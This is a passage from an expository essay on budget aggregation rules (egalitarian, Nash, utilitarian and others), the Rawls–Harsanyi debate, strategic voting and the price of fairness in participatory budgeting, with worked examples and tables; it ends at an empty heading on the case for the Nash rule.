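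The proof compares people in pairs. In any pair, at least one person's requests equal or exceed the other's on half or more of the projects, and so would satisfy the other person. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so somebody's requests satisfy at least $(n-1)/2$ others, as well as the person who made them.

No fixed split can promise this. Suppose the city divides its money equally among three projects, but everyone wants half for the first, half for the second and nothing for the third. Only the third project gets at least as much as people asked for, so nobody is satisfied, although the city could have satisfied everyone. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to total welfare, with rules that minimise the largest possible loss while still giving single-minded voters proportional shares.

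### When the city doesn't know who will use the services

A fixed allocation makes more sense when there are no votes, or when the votes will soon be out of date. A school building or a tram line may last fifty years, and many of the people who will use it are still children or haven't moved to the city yet. Current residents' priorities also change. Someone who never takes the bus may lose their driving licence, and under full equality this change wouldn't lower their satisfaction. These reasons are weaker for an annual budget, because the city can hold another vote next year. They matter most when a city sets a formula that will divide many future budgets.

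Rawls uses the uncertainty for a moral purpose. He asks which principles people would choose for their society from an *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance* that hides their social position, talents and aims. He compares their choice to one made by the *maximin* rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In the budget, a person who followed this rule without knowing their weights would choose 36, 9 and 4.

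Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1950s and drawn the opposite conclusion. He assumes that the chooser is equally likely to be anyone in the society and maximises expected utility, so the chooser picks the institutions with the highest average utility. Suppose the chooser for the city with 49 million is equally likely to care only about education, only about parks or only about transport. Splitting the budget into 3.5, 14 and 31.5 million then gives the highest expected satisfaction, about 8.7, but carries a one in three chance of ending up with 1.9.

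Harsanyi objects that maximin would have someone turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was. He argues that people who follow maximin implicitly assign probabilities, and treat ending up in the worst place in society as nearly certain. The budget example gives a milder version of this. A chooser who maximised expected satisfaction would pick 36, 9 and 4 only if they thought they had a 73% chance of caring solely about education, an 18% chance of caring solely about parks and an 8% chance of caring solely about transport. These probabilities come entirely from how well each service uses money, which is no evidence of what anyone is likely to want.

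Doing without probabilities doesn't lead inevitably to maximin either. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for such choices: equal chances, maximin, *minimax regret* and Hurwicz's criterion, a compromise between the best and worst outcomes. Minimax regret looks at how far each person falls short of the most they could have had, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the city with 49 million, where the single-minded voters could have had at most 7, 14 and 21, it leads to these results:

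| Criterion | Education, parks, transport (millions) | Satisfaction of the three single-minded voters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 36, 9, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Minimax regret | 2.8, 18.8, 27.3 | 1.7, 8.7, 15.7 |
| Equal chances | 3.5, 14, 31.5 | 1.9, 7.5, 16.8 |

Minimax regret is also a cautious rule and uses no probabilities, yet it gives education even less than Harsanyi's method does.

Rawls rejects the assumption that each party has an equal chance of being anyone, because nothing the parties know supports it. He thinks people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves, and want to be able to justify their choice to those descendants. Harsanyi replies that every descendant except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who gave the worst-off undue priority. Rawls also doubts that the chooser's expected utility means anything, since it adds up the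 values that different people place on their own lives, and the chooser has no aims of their own by which to judge those lives.

Rawls observes that the more people dislike risk, the closer the average principle comes to the difference principle. In the budget example, a chooser who maximised the expected logarithm of satisfaction would split the money equally, giving each service about 16.3 million. A more cautious chooser would move the split further towards 36, 9 and 4 million. Harsanyi would answer that his utilities already reflect people's attitudes to risk, so a further adjustment would count their caution twice.

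In a later article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and defends the first without relying on the second. He also answers examples like the doctor's by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi calls this defence inept, because a health service that allocates staff and money among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the doctor's choice on a large scale.

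Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the decision to allow probabilities is already a moral one, so neither side has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality. Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, calls the dispute a standoff. He finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but adds that a simple sum is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximise.

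Even Rawls's argument gives only limited support to an equitable city budget. He says that maximin is not generally a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty, and names three conditions that make it plausible: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hard to accept. A city that has just held a vote knows a good deal about its residents. They would probably care about the difference between 6 and 8.7, and most could accept a poor park. Unsafe water would be much harder to accept, but a city can prevent that with a guaranteed minimum. Rawls also applies his principle to the basic structure of society and measures people's prospects by goods such as income and liberty, not by their satisfaction with public services.

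## How does the egalitarian rule behave when it uses actual votes?

A city can avoid spending money on an ice rink that nobody wants if it applies the egalitarian rule only to the people who vote. The result then depends on the ballots, so voters may gain by voting dishonestly. Most research on this version of the rule assumes that the city doesn't charge people for their votes. The research covers two kinds of ballot, one where voters mark the services they like and one where they state their ideal split of the money.

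### Marking the services one likes

Suppose a city divides a leisure budget between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall, and a voter's satisfaction is the share of the money that goes to services they like. Kim likes the library and the sports centre, Leo likes only the concert hall, and Mia likes the sports centre and the concert hall. Aziz and colleagues use the leximin form of the egalitarian rule, which works in steps:

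1. Find the highest level of satisfaction that everyone can have. Kim and Leo like nothing in common, so they can't both have more than half. The concert hall gets half the money, and the library and the sports centre share the other half.
2. Hold the voters who can't rise any further at this level, and find the highest level that all the others can have. Mia already has half the budget from the concert hall and gains whatever goes to the sports centre. The sports centre therefore gets the whole of the other half, and Mia's satisfaction is 1.
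3. Continue until everyone's satisfaction is settled.

The plain egalitarian rule stops after the first step. It allows the second half to go to the library, which leaves Mia with 0.5 and benefits nobody. Leximin rules out such waste, so its result is Pareto efficient.

The rule also gives each of $n$ voters a satisfaction of at least $1/n$, a guarantee known as *individual fair share*. For each voter, the city could spend $1/n$ of the budget on a service that voter likes. Everyone would then have a satisfaction of at least $1/n$, and the egalitarian rule does at least as well for whoever is worst off. Aziz and colleagues think of this as each voter owning an equal part of the decision.

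In a city of 100,000 people, a guarantee of $1/n$ is almost nothing. But *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* points out that with $m$ services the rule also guarantees everyone a satisfaction of at least $1/m$, because an equal split would give that much to anyone who likes at least one service. With three services, for example, everyone's satisfaction is at least a third.

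### A lie that pays

Nora likes the library and the sports centre, Omar likes only the sports centre, and Pia likes only the concert hall. If they vote honestly, the library gets nothing, because money for the sports centre satisfies Nora just as much and also satisfies Omar. Aziz and colleagues use this case to show that Nora can gain by marking only the library.

| Nora's ballot | Library | Sports centre | Concert hall | Nora's true satisfaction | Omar | Pia |
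|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library and sports centre (honest) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Library only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After the lie, the rule has to fund the library to satisfy her, and she still enjoys the sports centre that the city funds for Omar.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved in 2005 that no rule can be Pareto efficient, be strategyproof and guarantee every voter $1/n$. Aziz and colleagues' statement of the theorem also requires the rule to treat all voters alike and all goods alike. In 2021, Brandl, Brandt and others strengthened the theorem by proving that an efficient and strategyproof rule can't even guarantee every voter more than zero.

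Any two of the three properties are compatible. The egalitarian rule is efficient and guarantees the fair share. The utilitarian rule, which funds the services with the most supporters, is efficient and strategyproof but can leave a minority with nothing. The *conditional utilitarian rule* is strategyproof and guarantees the fair share. For each voter, it spends $1/n$ of the budget on the service with the most supporters among those the voter likes, dividing the money equally if there is a tie.

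The conditional utilitarian rule can waste money, however. Suppose five voters like, respectively, services C and D; only D; A and B; A and C; and B and D. The rule gives 20% to A, 10% to B, 10% to C and 60% to D. Giving 30% to A and 70% to D would raise the satisfaction of the voter who likes only D from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In the worst case, another split could multiply everyone's satisfaction by a factor proportional to the cube root of the number of voters, $n$. Aziz and colleagues found much smaller losses in simulations with few voters.

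The theorem doesn't apply to small problems like Nora's. With at most three services or at most four voters, the conditional utilitarian rule is always efficient, so it has all three properties. The same is true for any number of services if they can be ordered so that the services each voter likes are consecutive, as might happen with time slots for a club meeting. In Nora's city, the conditional utilitarian rule gives the sports centre two thirds and the concert hall one third, so Nora gets her two thirds without lying. The egalitarian rule's weakness there comes from its aim of raising Pia from a third to a half.

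### Keeping people out of services they didn't mark

Nora benefits from her lie only because she can still use the sports centre after denying that she likes it. If the city admitted only people who had marked it, she would be left with the library's third and would have done better to be honest. Aziz and colleagues prove that under the egalitarian rule in its leximin form, nobody gains by lying if the city can exclude people from the services they claim to dislike.

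The proof deals separately with marking too many services and marking too few. Marking a service they don't like never helps a voter, even without exclusion, because it can only make them look better off than they are, and the rule gives priority to those who look worst off. Leaving out a service they do like can attract money, but with exclusion the voter can use only the services on the shorter list, and the honest list gives them at least as much. This is easiest to see for a voter who would be among the worst off after lying. Any split that gives everyone a certain level of satisfaction under the shorter list gives everyone at least that level under the honest one, so honesty can't reduce the lowest level.

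Exclusion suits a club that can turn people away from a meeting, or a cable television company, but not a station that broadcasts over the air. A city could issue cards for a library or a swimming pool, but it can't keep people off a pavement, and turning a child away from school because a parent hadn't voted for education would be indefensible. Exclusion is therefore mostly impractical or unacceptable for a budget of schools, parks and buses.

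### A thousand voters who count as one

The egalitarian rule counts a thousand identical voters as one, because any split satisfies them all equally. Aziz and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, since a voter gains nothing by voting if someone with the same preferences also votes. Nobody loses by voting either, but they argue that people who feel they make no difference may not vote, and the ballots then misrepresent public opinion.

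In a large city this would affect nearly everyone. With ten services, there are only 1,023 ways to mark at least one. If 100,000 people vote, at least about 99% of them must cast the same ballot as someone else, and any one of these voters could stay at home without changing the result.

A single dishonest vote, however, can have a large effect. Suppose the city has a thousand voters like Nora, a thousand like Omar and a thousand like Pia. If all vote honestly, the sports centre and the concert hall get half each. If one of the voters like Nora marks only the library, her ballot is of a new kind, so the rule has to take it into account too, and each service gets a third. Her lie raises the satisfaction of the thousand voters like Nora from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers that of the other two thousand from 1/2 to 1/3. In Wagner and Meir's mechanism, a single vote normally loses influence as the city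 grows, but here it can move a third of the budget in a city of any size.

Several fairness conditions take the size of a group into account. Aziz and colleagues' *unanimous fair share* requires that any group of voters with identical ballots get a satisfaction at least equal to its share of the voters. *Group fair share* extends this to groups whose members disagree. The services that at least one member likes must together receive a share of the budget at least equal to the group's share of the voters. If 999 voters support only education and one supports only transport, both conditions require at least 99.9% of the budget to go to education, whereas the egalitarian rule splits it evenly.

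The Nash rule meets both conditions. It also meets *average fair share*, which requires that any group whose members all like the same service have an average satisfaction at least equal to the group's share of the voters.

Aziz and colleagues see a use for a rule that ignores how many people share a preference. If a club has to offer its members some important training, it makes sense to ensure that everyone can attend some of the sessions, however few people share a particular timetable. But they think the number of people should definitely matter in participatory budgeting.

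### How much can a voter gain?

The impossibility theorem shows that some lie will raise a voter's satisfaction, but not by how much. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* measures the possible gain by the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a voter can ever multiply their satisfaction by lying. Nora's lie multiplies hers by 4/3.

Under the egalitarian rule with $m$ services, the incentive ratio can't exceed $m$, because an honest voter's satisfaction is at least $1/m$ and nobody's can be more than 1. The paper gives examples where the ratio reaches $(m-2)/2$. With ten services, it is therefore between 4 and 10.

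The smallest of these cases has nine voters and eight services. Each voter likes exactly one of A, B and C, together with some of P, Q, R, S and T:

| Voters who like A | Voters who like B | Voters who like C |
|---|---|---|
| A, P, Q, R, S, T | B, P | C, P |
| A, Q | B, Q | C, Q |
| A, R, S | B, S, T | C, R, T |

If everyone is honest, A, B and C get a third each, and all nine voters have a satisfaction of 1/3. But suppose the voter with the long list marks only P. The best the city can then do for the worst-off is to give 2/7 each to P and Q and 1/7 each to R, S and T. The liar likes all five, so their satisfaction triples to 1, while that of the other eight voters falls to 2/7.

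The Nash rule does much better. Its incentive ratio is exactly 2, however many voters and services there are, and even voters who coordinate their lies can't all more than double their satisfaction. The result also holds when satisfaction is any non-negative function with diminishing returns that isn't always zero. This includes the weighted sums in Wagner and Meir's model if no service has a negative benefit.

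The proof uses the ratio of each voter's satisfaction after one voter lies to their satisfaction if everyone had been honest. At the split that maximises the product of satisfactions, no switch to another split can make these $n$ ratios add up to more than $n$. One voter's ballot, true or false, also can't reduce the product of the other voters' satisfactions below $1/e$, about 37%, of its highest possible value. Spread over $n-1$ people, this loss is small enough that their ratios still add up to more than $n-2$. The liar's own ratio therefore can't be more than 2, because the total would then exceed $n$.

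The incentive ratio is at least 2 for every rule that satisfies average fair share, and for every rule that maximises a sum in which each further unit of satisfaction counts for less, as on the Priority View. The paper proves the same for efficient rules that meet group fair share and a few basic conditions. A city could get below 2 by letting the Nash rule decide only part of the budget and dividing the rest equally. The paper gives an example with an incentive ratio between 6/5 and 4/3, but with ten services the votes would decide only an eleventh of the money.

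Two other rules treat each voter as controlling $1/n$ of the budget. The *maximum payment rule* finds the service with the most supporters, spends their shares on it, removes the service and those voters, and repeats with the remaining voters. The *fair utilitarian rule* also starts with the most popular services but gives more and more weight to voters whose shares it hasn't yet spent. Both rules' incentive ratios grow in proportion to the number of voters.

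Worst cases may be rare, so the paper also simulates elections with 100 voters and ten services. It generates a thousand sets of ballots in each of three ways: at random, by how close voters are to services in an imaginary space, and as noisy versions of a common ranking. The table gives the range across the three methods. The last column shows the largest factor by which any one voter could multiply their satisfaction, averaged over the elections.

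| Rule | Elections in which some lie pays | Average of the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 1.73–1.74 |
| Nash | 100% | 1.11–1.18 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 1.10–1.17 |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 1.29–2.52 |

The egalitarian rule's problem therefore also occurs outside contrived examples. In a typical simulated election, someone could raise their satisfaction by nearly three quarters under the egalitarian rule, compared with less than a fifth under the Nash rule. The fair utilitarian rule does far better than its worst case suggests.

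These figures assume that a voter who lies knows all the other ballots, which no real voter does. But under the egalitarian rule, the lie that helps the voter is often simply to mark only the services they like that would otherwise get no money. Voters may be able to guess which those are from last year's budget.

### Stating an ideal split

Most of the results for voters who state their ideal split assume that they dislike a budget in proportion to its $\ell_1$ distance from that ideal. The egalitarian rule then minimises the largest distance and breaks ties by leximin.

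When the budget covers only education and one other service, the rule gives education the midpoint between the highest and lowest shares that voters request for it, so the other votes don't affect the result. If 999 residents want 60% for education and one wants 0%, education gets 30%.

In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023) test this rule and seven others for ten properties. Four of the rules are most relevant here. The average rule takes the mean of the ballots, and the utilitarian rule minimises the sum of the distances. The *independent markets* rule, devised by Freeman and colleagues, takes the median of the voters' proposals and some artificial ones for each service. It adjusts the artificial proposals until the medians add up to the whole budget.

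| Property | Average | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Independent markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all voters want the same share for a service, it gets that share | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportional when each voter wants only one service | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A service never loses money when a voter moves money to it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If two districts reach the same result separately, they also reach it together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
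| Nobody loses by voting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategyproof | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A "no" means that the property fails in some cases, but not necessarily in all. With two voters, for example, the egalitarian rule gives the same result as the average and is efficient and proportional.

The egalitarian rule's efficiency has some practical value. If one voter wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another wants (0.8, 0, 0.2), the egalitarian rule chooses (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), as most people probably would. The independent markets rule gives the first service only 0.6, although both voters want 0.8.

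The egalitarian rule is far from strategyproof, because a lie is as effective in a large city as in a small one. Elkind and colleagues consider one voter who wants 80% of the budget to go to education when everyone else wants 20%. The egalitarian rule gives education 50%, but if that voter claims to want 100%, it gives 60%. Under the average rule with a thousand voters, the same lie moves education's share from 20.06% to 20.08%.

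Even a moderate voter can do this. If the extremes are 20% and 80%, someone who wants 55% can claim 90% and move the midpoint from 50% to exactly 55%. If other voters exaggerate too, soon one person will ask for 100% and another for nothing. Education then gets 50% whatever the rest of the city wants, so the votes have no more influence than under the equitable allocation.

The rule can also take money from a service because its support has grown. Elkind and colleagues prove this with an example of four voters and four services:

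| | Education | Parks | Transport | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, at first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quinn, later | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rosa | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Sam | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Tara | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Result at first** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Result later** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Quinn's vote changes to move half the budget from education to libraries, and nobody else's vote changes, yet the libraries' share falls from 50% to 40%. Before the change, all four voters are at a distance of 1 from the result. Quinn's new ideal is closer to Sam's and Tara's, so the rule can now bring everyone to within 0.8. To do so, it must give libraries no more than 40%, because Rosa wants nothing for them and would otherwise be more than 0.8 away. Nobody has yet settled whether this can happen with only three services or only three voters.

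A service's share can also change when voters change their minds only about other services. If three voters each want the whole budget for a different service, each service gets a third. If the voter who wanted transport switches to parks, education's share rises from a third to a half, although nobody has changed their view of education. Of the eight rules that Elkind and colleagues test, only the average rule always avoids this. They prove that, with three or more services, no other rule avoids it while also treating all voters alike and adopting any share on which everyone agrees.

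### A second impossibility

No rule in the table is simultaneously efficient, proportional and strategyproof. In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) prove that no such rule exists when there are at least three services and at least three voters, who judge budgets by $\ell_1$ distance. Proportionality is a weak requirement here because it applies only when each voter wants the whole budget spent on a single service.

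The last step of the proof concerns three voters whose ideal splits between education, parks and transport are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Brandt and colleagues first show what the three properties require if one of the voters lies:

- If the voter who wants no transport claims to want only education, the result must be (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). This is at a distance of 1/3 from their true ideal, so an honest vote must bring them at least as close. Transport can then get at most 1/6.
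- If the voter who wants no education claims to want only transport, the result must be (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). This too is at a distance of 1/3 from the liar's true ideal, so by the same reasoning transport must get at least 1/3 when everyone is honest.

They can't both be true. The limits follow because the $\ell_1$ distance is always at least twice the difference on any one service. Brandt and colleagues prove the same impossibility for voters who look only at the service where the budget is furthest from their ideal, and they conjecture that it holds for a whole family of distance measures in between.

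This theorem is a weaker defence of the egalitarian rule than the theorem about approval ballots. With approval ballots the rule has two of the three properties, the most any rule can have, but here it has only efficiency. The utilitarian rule is both efficient and strategyproof, and the independent markets rule is both strategyproof and proportional.

Brandt and colleagues show that with two services, among rules whose result changes continuously with the votes, only one is both strategyproof and proportional, and it is also efficient. It adds $n+1$ artificial votes, spaced evenly from 0 to 100%, to the $n$ real ones and takes the median. If three voters want 80%, 20% and 20% for education, the artificial votes are 0, 33%, 67% and 100%, and the median of all seven is 33%. If the first voter claims to want 100%, the median is still 33%, whereas the egalitarian rule's result would rise from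 50% to 60%.

For three or more services, Brandt and colleagues avoid the impossibility by changing the measure of satisfaction. They object that distance gives too little weight to whether a service gets nothing. Measured by distance, a citizen who wants to divide money among four districts in the proportions 40, 40, 10 and 10 would be indifferent between 50, 30, 10, 10 and 40, 40, 20, 0, although the second leaves a district without funds. They suggest calculating the fraction of the desired amount that each service the voter wants to fund receives, and using the smallest fraction as the voter's satisfaction. By this measure, the citizen's satisfaction is 0.75 with the first budget and zero with the second. The Nash rule is then efficient, proportional and strategyproof, even against groups of voters.

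The egalitarian rule has the same problems under the new measure. A voter who wants only one service has a satisfaction equal to that service's share, so among such voters the rule still ignores how many support each service. Voters can also still gain by lying. If one voter wants 80% for education and another wants 20%, honest votes produce an even split, which gives the first voter 62.5% of what they wanted for education. By claiming to want 100%, the first voter raises education's share to 55.6% and their own satisfaction from 0.625 to 0.694.

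## What lies between equal satisfaction and the greatest total?

In the example where 70% of voters support education and 30% support transport, the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules give education 100%, 70% and 50% of the budget. In *Budget Division Via Continuous Thiele's Rules*, Wagner and Meir describe a family of rules that can give education any share from 50% to 100% in this example. They also work out how much satisfaction the voters as a whole and the worst-off voter can lose under each rule.

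### A number for aversion to inequality

Each rule in the family chooses the allocation that maximises

$$\sum_i f(\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is voter $i$'s satisfaction, measured by overlap, and $f$ is a function that rises at a falling rate. This is the Priority View written as a voting rule. How much more a worse-off person's gain counts depends on what Wagner and Meir call the *inequality aversion* of $f$:

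$$\lambda=-\frac{t\,f''(t)}{f'(t)}.$$

(The definition in their article swaps $f'$ and $f''$, so it would give $t^2$ for the logarithm instead of the 1 that they list.) Economists use the same ratio to describe how much a person dislikes financial risk.

In general $\lambda$ can vary with the level of satisfaction $t$, but it is constant if $f'(t)=t^{-\lambda}$. That gives $f(t)=\ln t$ for $\lambda=1$ and $f(t)=t^{1-\lambda}/(1-\lambda)$ otherwise. A small gain to one person then counts $2^\lambda$ times as much as the same gain to someone twice as satisfied.

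To see what this does to a budget, suppose $s_1$ voters want only education and $s_2$ want only transport. At the best split, moving a little money either way must leave the sum unchanged, so $s_1f'(x_1)=s_2f'(x_2)$. This gives

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2}=\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Weight of a gain to someone half as satisfied | Education's share with 70% support |
|---|---|---|
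| 0 (utilitarian) | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 84.5% |
| 1 (Nash) | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 4 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 52.1% |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | no limit | 50% |

At $\lambda=0$ every gain counts equally. At $\lambda=1$ the rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of satisfaction, or equivalently the product of the satisfactions. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule slowly approaches absolute priority for the less satisfied. Leximin would let a thousand residents fall from 9 to 4 to raise one from 3 to 3.01, whereas a rule in this family would do so only if $\lambda$ were about 33 or more.

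Wagner and Meir also apply the family to a parliament. Three parties win 500, 300 and 250 votes, and a voter's satisfaction is their party's share of the seats.

| $\lambda$ | Function | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $\sqrt t$ | 62.1%, 22.4%, 15.5% |
| 1 | $\ln t$ | 47.6%, 28.6%, 23.8% |
| 2 | $-1/t$ | 40.3%, 31.2%, 28.5% |

They suggest the first row for a country that wants stable coalitions, and the last for one where a simple majority decides everything and smaller parties need protection. The first row not only helps a coalition form but also lets a party with less than half the votes govern alone, which happens whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.86.

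Every rule in the family is Pareto efficient, and nobody loses by voting. None is strategyproof, because the same lie works for every $f$ in the family. If one voter wants (0.5, 0.5) and another wants (0, 1), the result is (0.25, 0.75), and the first voter's overlap is 0.75. By claiming to want (1, 0), the first voter gets (0.5, 0.5). Wagner and Meir's earlier mechanism also trades total satisfaction for equality, through a bias weight $K$, but it uses payments that reward honesty.

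### How much each rule can lose

A rule's loss in total satisfaction is the percentage by which the total falls short of the utilitarian rule's. For three or more services, Wagner and Meir state that a rule whose inequality aversion never exceeds $\lambda$ loses at most

$$1-\left(\frac1m\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The proof shows that a service can hold a share $x$ of the budget only if it has at least $x^\lambda$ times as many supporters as any service that the utilitarian rule would give more money. This limits spending on unpopular services. With four or more services, the last step of the proof gives a maximum loss of $1-(1/(m-1))^\lambda$, which is slightly lower than the theorem states. For the Nash rule with ten services, this lowers the maximum loss from 90% to 88.9%.

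Even the stronger bound seems far from the truth. For single-minded voters, Wagner and Meir find the exact worst case. One service has the largest following, with a share $x$ of the budget, and the others have equal, smaller followings. The loss is

$$\max_{0<x<1}\left(1-\left(\frac{1-x}{(m-1)x}\right)^{\lambda}\right)(1-x).$$

For the Nash rule, this is 51.9% with ten services and 17.2% with two. The loss in the example with 70% and 30% is almost as large, at 17.1%. Nobody has shown whether less extreme ballots can lead to a larger loss under overlap.

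The loss to the worst-off is the percentage by which the lowest satisfaction falls short of what the egalitarian rule would achieve. For single-minded voters, Wagner and Meir put the maximum at

$$1-\frac{2}{1+(n-1)^{1/\lambda}},$$

which is the loss when $n-1$ voters face one. (The main text gives the condition as an inequality aversion of at most $\lambda$, but the appendix correctly says at least $\lambda$.)

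This formula is wrong for some large values of $\lambda$, because it assumes that the worst case always involves only two services. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and three services have 1, 500 and 500 supporters. The lone supporter's service gets 21.2% of the budget instead of a third, a loss of 36.5%, but the formula gives a maximum loss of 33.2%. The assumption holds up to a $\lambda$ of about 2.4. Above that, three or more services can produce a larger loss than two if there are enough voters.

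The table assumes ten services and 100 voters, except for the exact worst case for the total, which covers any number of voters. The worst-off column uses the corrected figure for $\lambda=5$.

| $\lambda$ | Loss of total: limit for all ballots | Loss of total: worst case, single-minded | Loss to the worst-off: worst case, single-minded | Satisfaction guaranteed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
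| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 35.6% | 99.98% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 51.9% | 98% | 1% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 1% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 79.3% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
| ∞ | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The guarantee in the last column holds for all ballots. It is $n^{-1/\lambda}$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1, and the larger of $1/n$ and $1/(m\,n^{1/\lambda})$ when $\lambda$ is greater than 1. So every rule from Nash to egalitarian gives each voter at least the individual fair share of $1/n$. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum also limits the loss of total satisfaction, so the values in the second column fall again for large $\lambda$.

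For the worst-off, Wagner and Meir also prove a bound that covers all ballots. If $E$ is the loss as a fraction, then

$$\frac{E}{(1-E)^{\lambda}}\le m(n-1).$$

With ten services and 100 voters, this bound limits the loss to 76% at $\lambda=5$, 53% at $\lambda=10$ and 9% at $\lambda=100$. It therefore guarantees a result close to the egalitarian one only when inequality aversion is very high.

The two kinds of worst case don't occur together. If 99 voters want education and one wants transport, the Nash rule gives the lone voter 1% instead of 50%, a 98% loss, which is the maximum. But the total is only about 1% below its highest possible value, because the rule gives nearly all the money to education.

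*Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules* (Wagner and Meir, 2024), an earlier version of the article, called the Nash rule the point of "exact balance" between total and egalitarian satisfaction. The bounds don't support that description. In the table's setting, the two worst-case losses for single-minded voters are equal, at about 71%, when $\lambda$ is about 2.6, and this value of $\lambda$ changes with the numbers of voters and services.

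### The price of fairness when voters approve services

Researchers studied the same trade-offs earlier for approval ballots, on which voters mark the services they like. In *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) ask how much of the greatest possible total a fair rule can guarantee.

Even the individual fair share can be expensive. Suppose that 12 voters choose among ten services. Three like only the first, and each of the other nine likes a different service. Everyone is entitled to a satisfaction of 1/12, so the nine less popular services must get at least 1/12 each, leaving 3/12 for the first. The total is then at most

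$$3\times\tfrac{3}{12}+9\times\tfrac{1}{12}=1.5,$$

half of the 3 that the utilitarian rule would achieve. With $m$ services, no rule that respects the individual fair share can guarantee more than $2/\sqrt m$ of the greatest total.

Michorzewski and colleagues show that a stronger fairness condition hardly reduces total satisfaction any further. Average fair share gives the supporters of the most popular service an average satisfaction at least equal to their share of the voters. The same reasoning then applies to the most popular service among the remaining voters, and so on, and the sum of these amounts is a minimum for the total. They state this minimum as $2/\sqrt m-2/m$ of the greatest possible total, although the last line of their derivation simplifies to the higher figure of $2/(\sqrt m+1)$. The higher figure is exact for the Nash rule. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* proves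 that no rule that gives single-minded groups their proportional shares can guarantee more.

The conditional utilitarian rule always gives a total at least as high as the Nash rule's. The egalitarian rule guarantees only $1/m$ of the greatest total. Michorzewski and colleagues also simulated elections with 1,000 voters each, drawing ballots from voters' positions on a map, at random, or from noisy versions of three common rankings. They ran 500 elections of each kind. The table gives the percentage of the greatest total that each rule kept with ten services.

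| Rule | Guaranteed | Average, by type of ballot | Lowest result, by type of ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 48% | 92–99% | 73–96% |
| Nash | 48% | 86–97% | 67–91% |
| Egalitarian | 10% | 72–97% | 49–90% |

With completely random ballots, the egalitarian and Nash rules both averaged 97% of the greatest possible total satisfaction. The difference was largest when voters were placed on a map, where the egalitarian rule averaged 72% and the Nash rule 86%. The guarantee of 10% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary elections, but total satisfaction under the egalitarian rule does tend to fall further below the maximum when voters' tastes follow a pattern.

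Rules between utilitarian and Nash can raise the guaranteed total, but they guarantee less to small groups. With $f(t)=\sqrt t$, an inequality aversion of 0.5, the guaranteed total shrinks no faster than the cube root of the number of services grows, compared with the square root under the Nash rule. But voters who like a common service and make up 20% of the electorate are guaranteed an average satisfaction of only 4%, compared with 20% under the Nash rule. For such a group with half the electorate, the guarantee is 25% instead of 50%.

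In *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, Tang, Wang and Zhang measure how much fairness to groups can reduce the satisfaction of the worst-off voter. Guaranteeing each individual's fair share causes no reduction, because the egalitarian rule already provides it. But any rule that gives identical voters an influence proportional to their number can reduce the lowest satisfaction to $2/n$ of its maximum. The worst case again has $n-1$ voters on one side and one on the other, and the lone voter gets $1/n$ when $1/2$ was possible.

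The Nash rule is never much worse than that, since it keeps at least $2/n-1/n^2$ of the highest possible minimum. The proof uses the ratio of each voter's satisfaction under the egalitarian rule to their satisfaction under the Nash rule. These $n$ ratios can't add up to more than $n$. If the Nash rule fell below the guarantee, the worst-off voter's ratio would be more than $n^2/(2n-1)$ and everyone else's more than $n/(2n-1)$, so the sum would exceed $n$.

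The utilitarian rule gives the worst-off no guarantee. The conditional utilitarian rule's guarantee is between $1/n$ and $1/(n-3)$ of the highest possible minimum. It achieves a higher total than the Nash rule, but in a large city it protects the worst-off about half as well.

### The case for the Nash rule

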